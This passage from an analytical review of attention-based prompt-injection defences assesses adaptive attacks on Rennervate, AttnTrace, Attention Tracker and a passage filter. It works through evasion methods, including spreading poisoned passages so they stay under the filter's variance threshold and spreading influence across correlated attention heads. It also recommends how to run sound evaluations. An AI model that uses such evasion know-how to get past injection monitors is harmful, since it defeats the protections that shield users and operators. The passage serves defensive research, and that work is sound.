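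Zhong and colleagues tested Rennervate, which deletes single tokens that look injected, against two kinds of adaptive attacker. The first had no access to internal values and used a language model to write injected instructions and revise them based on the responses, with up to 20 attempts in one version and 70 in the other. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time on all five models. With Rennervate, they succeeded at most 2% of the time on four models, but 19% and 9% on Llama 3.

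The description doesn't make clear whether the attacker received responses from the defended system. If the program refined its text against the undefended model and the researchers added Rennervate afterwards, the attack adapted to the model but not to the defence. The Llama 3 results fit this reading, since the version with 70 attempts did worse than the one with 20, and more attempts against the defended system should have helped. With 100 cases per version, though, the difference could be partly due to chance.

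The second attacker clearly targeted the defence, using a 500-step search on Llama 2 to try to make the model obey the injected instruction and Rennervate's detector label every token as clean. The attack worked between 93% and 99.5% of the time without the defence and at most 5% with it. An ordinary search that ignored the detector did about as well against Rennervate, averaging 2.2% success over the five datasets compared with 2.4% for the adaptive version.

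Rennervate may therefore be hard to evade, or the search may have been poor at evading it. If evading the detector weakened the attack, a search that made progress towards evasion should have produced text that worked less well on the undefended model. The text worked almost as well as before, which suggests that the search made little progress towards evasion. Success rates alone can't confirm this, but the detector's scores at the start and end of the search would show whether it made progress.

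These three tests cover injected instructions and false passages, but not altered words or distractors chosen to evade an attention-based defence. They also don't cover Attention Tracker, which uses only a few heads. The attacker in Gupta and Tembey's comparison of internal signals never saw the detectors' scores. Attention Tracker's high AUROC for successful attacks therefore applies to an attacker who wants to control the model but isn't trying to avoid detection.

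### Can an attack control the answer without leaving a trace?

The argument for premise 5 is that only attention carries information between tokens, so text that changes the answer must receive some attention weight in at least one head. An attacker who wants the model to obey an instruction can't avoid that weight, because the model has to use the instruction to obey it.

Choudhary and colleagues express the idea of an undetectable attack as a game. A defender receives two sets of passages, one clean and one containing poisoned passages, and has to guess which is which. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the defender's advantage is

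$$\text{Adv} = \left|\,P(\text{defender wins}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right|$$

An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with a realistic amount of computing power has an advantage above τ. In the researchers' tests with successful fixed attacks, a defender who always picked the set with the more uneven attention won 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28. Premise 5 means that every successful attack gives a defender who reads attention a substantial advantage.

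The game is easier than real detection because a real defender has no clean version to compare against. One successful defender is enough to show that an attack isn't stealthy, but showing that it is stealthy requires ruling out every possible defender. The attacks that got past the passage filter therefore disprove premise 5 for that filter, but not for every way of reading attention.

The argument against the premise is that an attack can influence the model without drawing unusual attention to any particular text in any particular head. A successful attack must have influence, but it can spread that influence over places that each look normal.

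Spreading it over several passages is enough to defeat the passage filter. Suppose four of ten passages are poisoned and each gets 16% of the attention, while the six genuine ones get 6% each. The variance is

$$\frac{4\,(16-10)^2 + 6\,(6-10)^2}{10} = 24$$

This is below the filter's threshold of 26.2, so the filter removes nothing, although the poisoned passages receive 64% of the attention. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can fail when several passages are poisoned. They also point out that if true and false evidence are equally common, no defence can tell them apart without outside information.

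Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason why several malicious texts draw less attention each. For *m* tokens that support the attacker's answer, they prove that the largest attention weight on any of them satisfies

$$a_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\,e^{-c\sqrt{m}}}$$

where *c* depends on the length of the query and on how much the keys of these tokens differ. Unless the keys are identical, the limit doesn't keep falling as *m* grows. With *c* = 0.5, it is 0.43 for five tokens, 0.33 for 18 and 0.60 for 100, so the formula supports the claim only for very similar tokens. The researchers' measurements are more convincing. They replaced clean passages with poisoned ones, keeping the total length the same, and the largest attention weight on a poisoned token fell steadily.

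Splitting one instruction into parts seems to be less effective. When Wang and colleagues spread an instruction over four places in a document, they found current models fairly resistant, so to test AttnTrace they had to leave out the user's instruction. The five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest included 77% to 87% of the malicious ones on average, and the top ten included 88% to 98%.

An attack can also spread its influence over many attention heads so that no single head looks unusual. Suppose a head's attention to the intruding text normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.02, and an attack adds 0.01 in each of 100 heads. If the heads vary independently, the sum over three heads, about as many as Attention Tracker uses in Llama 3, shifts by 0.03 against a standard deviation of about 0.035. The sum over all 100 shifts by 1.0 against a standard deviation of 0.2, which is easy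 to detect. But if the heads all rise and fall together, the standard deviation of the sum over 100 heads is 2.0, and the attack stays hidden. Reading more heads makes evasion harder, but how much harder depends on how closely the model's heads vary together.

The influence can also pass through other tokens, as it apparently did in the distractor experiments by Kukreja and colleagues. A detector that measures only the attention from the last prompt token, or from the answer, would miss much of that influence.

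Choudhary and colleagues consider it fundamental that a successful attack must have an unusual influence on the answer, but they treat attention as only a convenient proxy for that influence. They think existing attacks leave traces in attention because nobody designed them to avoid doing so. They leave open whether an attack's influence could be present in the model's internal values but take too much computation to find.

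So premise 5 is true in the weak sense that an attack has to use attention somewhere. A defence needs the stronger claim that an attack has to push the quantity the defence measures outside its normal range. That claim is false for the passage filter and remains unproven for AttnTrace and Rennervate.

### Filtering the output in application code

Some defences don't depend on how the attack influences the model. In a 2026 evaluation of nine defence configurations, only output filtering in application code withstood the attacks. This method uses an ordinary program to search the model's answer for a secret, such as a password, and block the answer if the secret appears.

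The program compares strings and doesn't follow instructions in the text, so an attacker can't manipulate it as they might manipulate a language model. Even an attacker who completely controls the model's answer gains nothing if the program blocks that answer. But it blocks the secret only in the forms it checks for. A looser check covers more forms but also blocks more harmless answers.

Output filtering works for secrets because the developer knows them in advance and no legitimate answer should contain them. If an altered word or a distractor makes a model label a positive review "negative", a filter can't recognise the error from the label alone, because "negative" is the right label for other reviews. A program can reject an answer that is neither "positive" nor "negative", but it would have to do the task itself to find out which of the two is right. The success of output filtering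 is therefore not evidence that it protects against word-level attacks, distractors or false passages.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a trend since 2024 towards enforcing an agent's security outside the model instead of training the model to refuse malicious instructions. Application code can check an agent's actions as well as its words. For example, a rule that allows payments only to approved accounts blocks a payment to a stranger, even if the model obeys an injected order to make it. But if a document gives a false amount, the rule doesn't stop the agent from overpaying an approved supplier.

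### What a sound evaluation should report

An evaluation should state whether the attacker could see only the model's answers or also alarms, exact detector scores or internal values. It should also state whether the answers came from the defended system, a detail missing from Rennervate's test without internal access.

The attacker's budget of attempts or computation matters as much as their knowledge. Success rates after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts are more informative than one final figure, because if the rate is still rising at the end, an attacker who kept trying would do better. For automatic searches, success rates can be reported against the number of steps and the computing time instead.

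Fixed and adaptive attacks should be tested on the same questions, with and without the defence, and on enough questions to give a narrow confidence interval. With no successes in 20 cases, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The evaluation should also count wrong answers other than the one the attacker wanted. It should report the false positive rate and clean accuracy at the threshold used in the attack test, because a detector that flags every input can't be evaded but is useless.

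Finally, the attacker should target the quantity the defence computes, and the evaluation should report how far it moved. If the detector's score stays suspicious throughout the search, the search has failed, and a better one might succeed. If the score falls to a harmless level and the attack still works, premise 5 is false for that detector. If many different searches reach a harmless score only by making the attack fail, that is good evidence that the premise holds.
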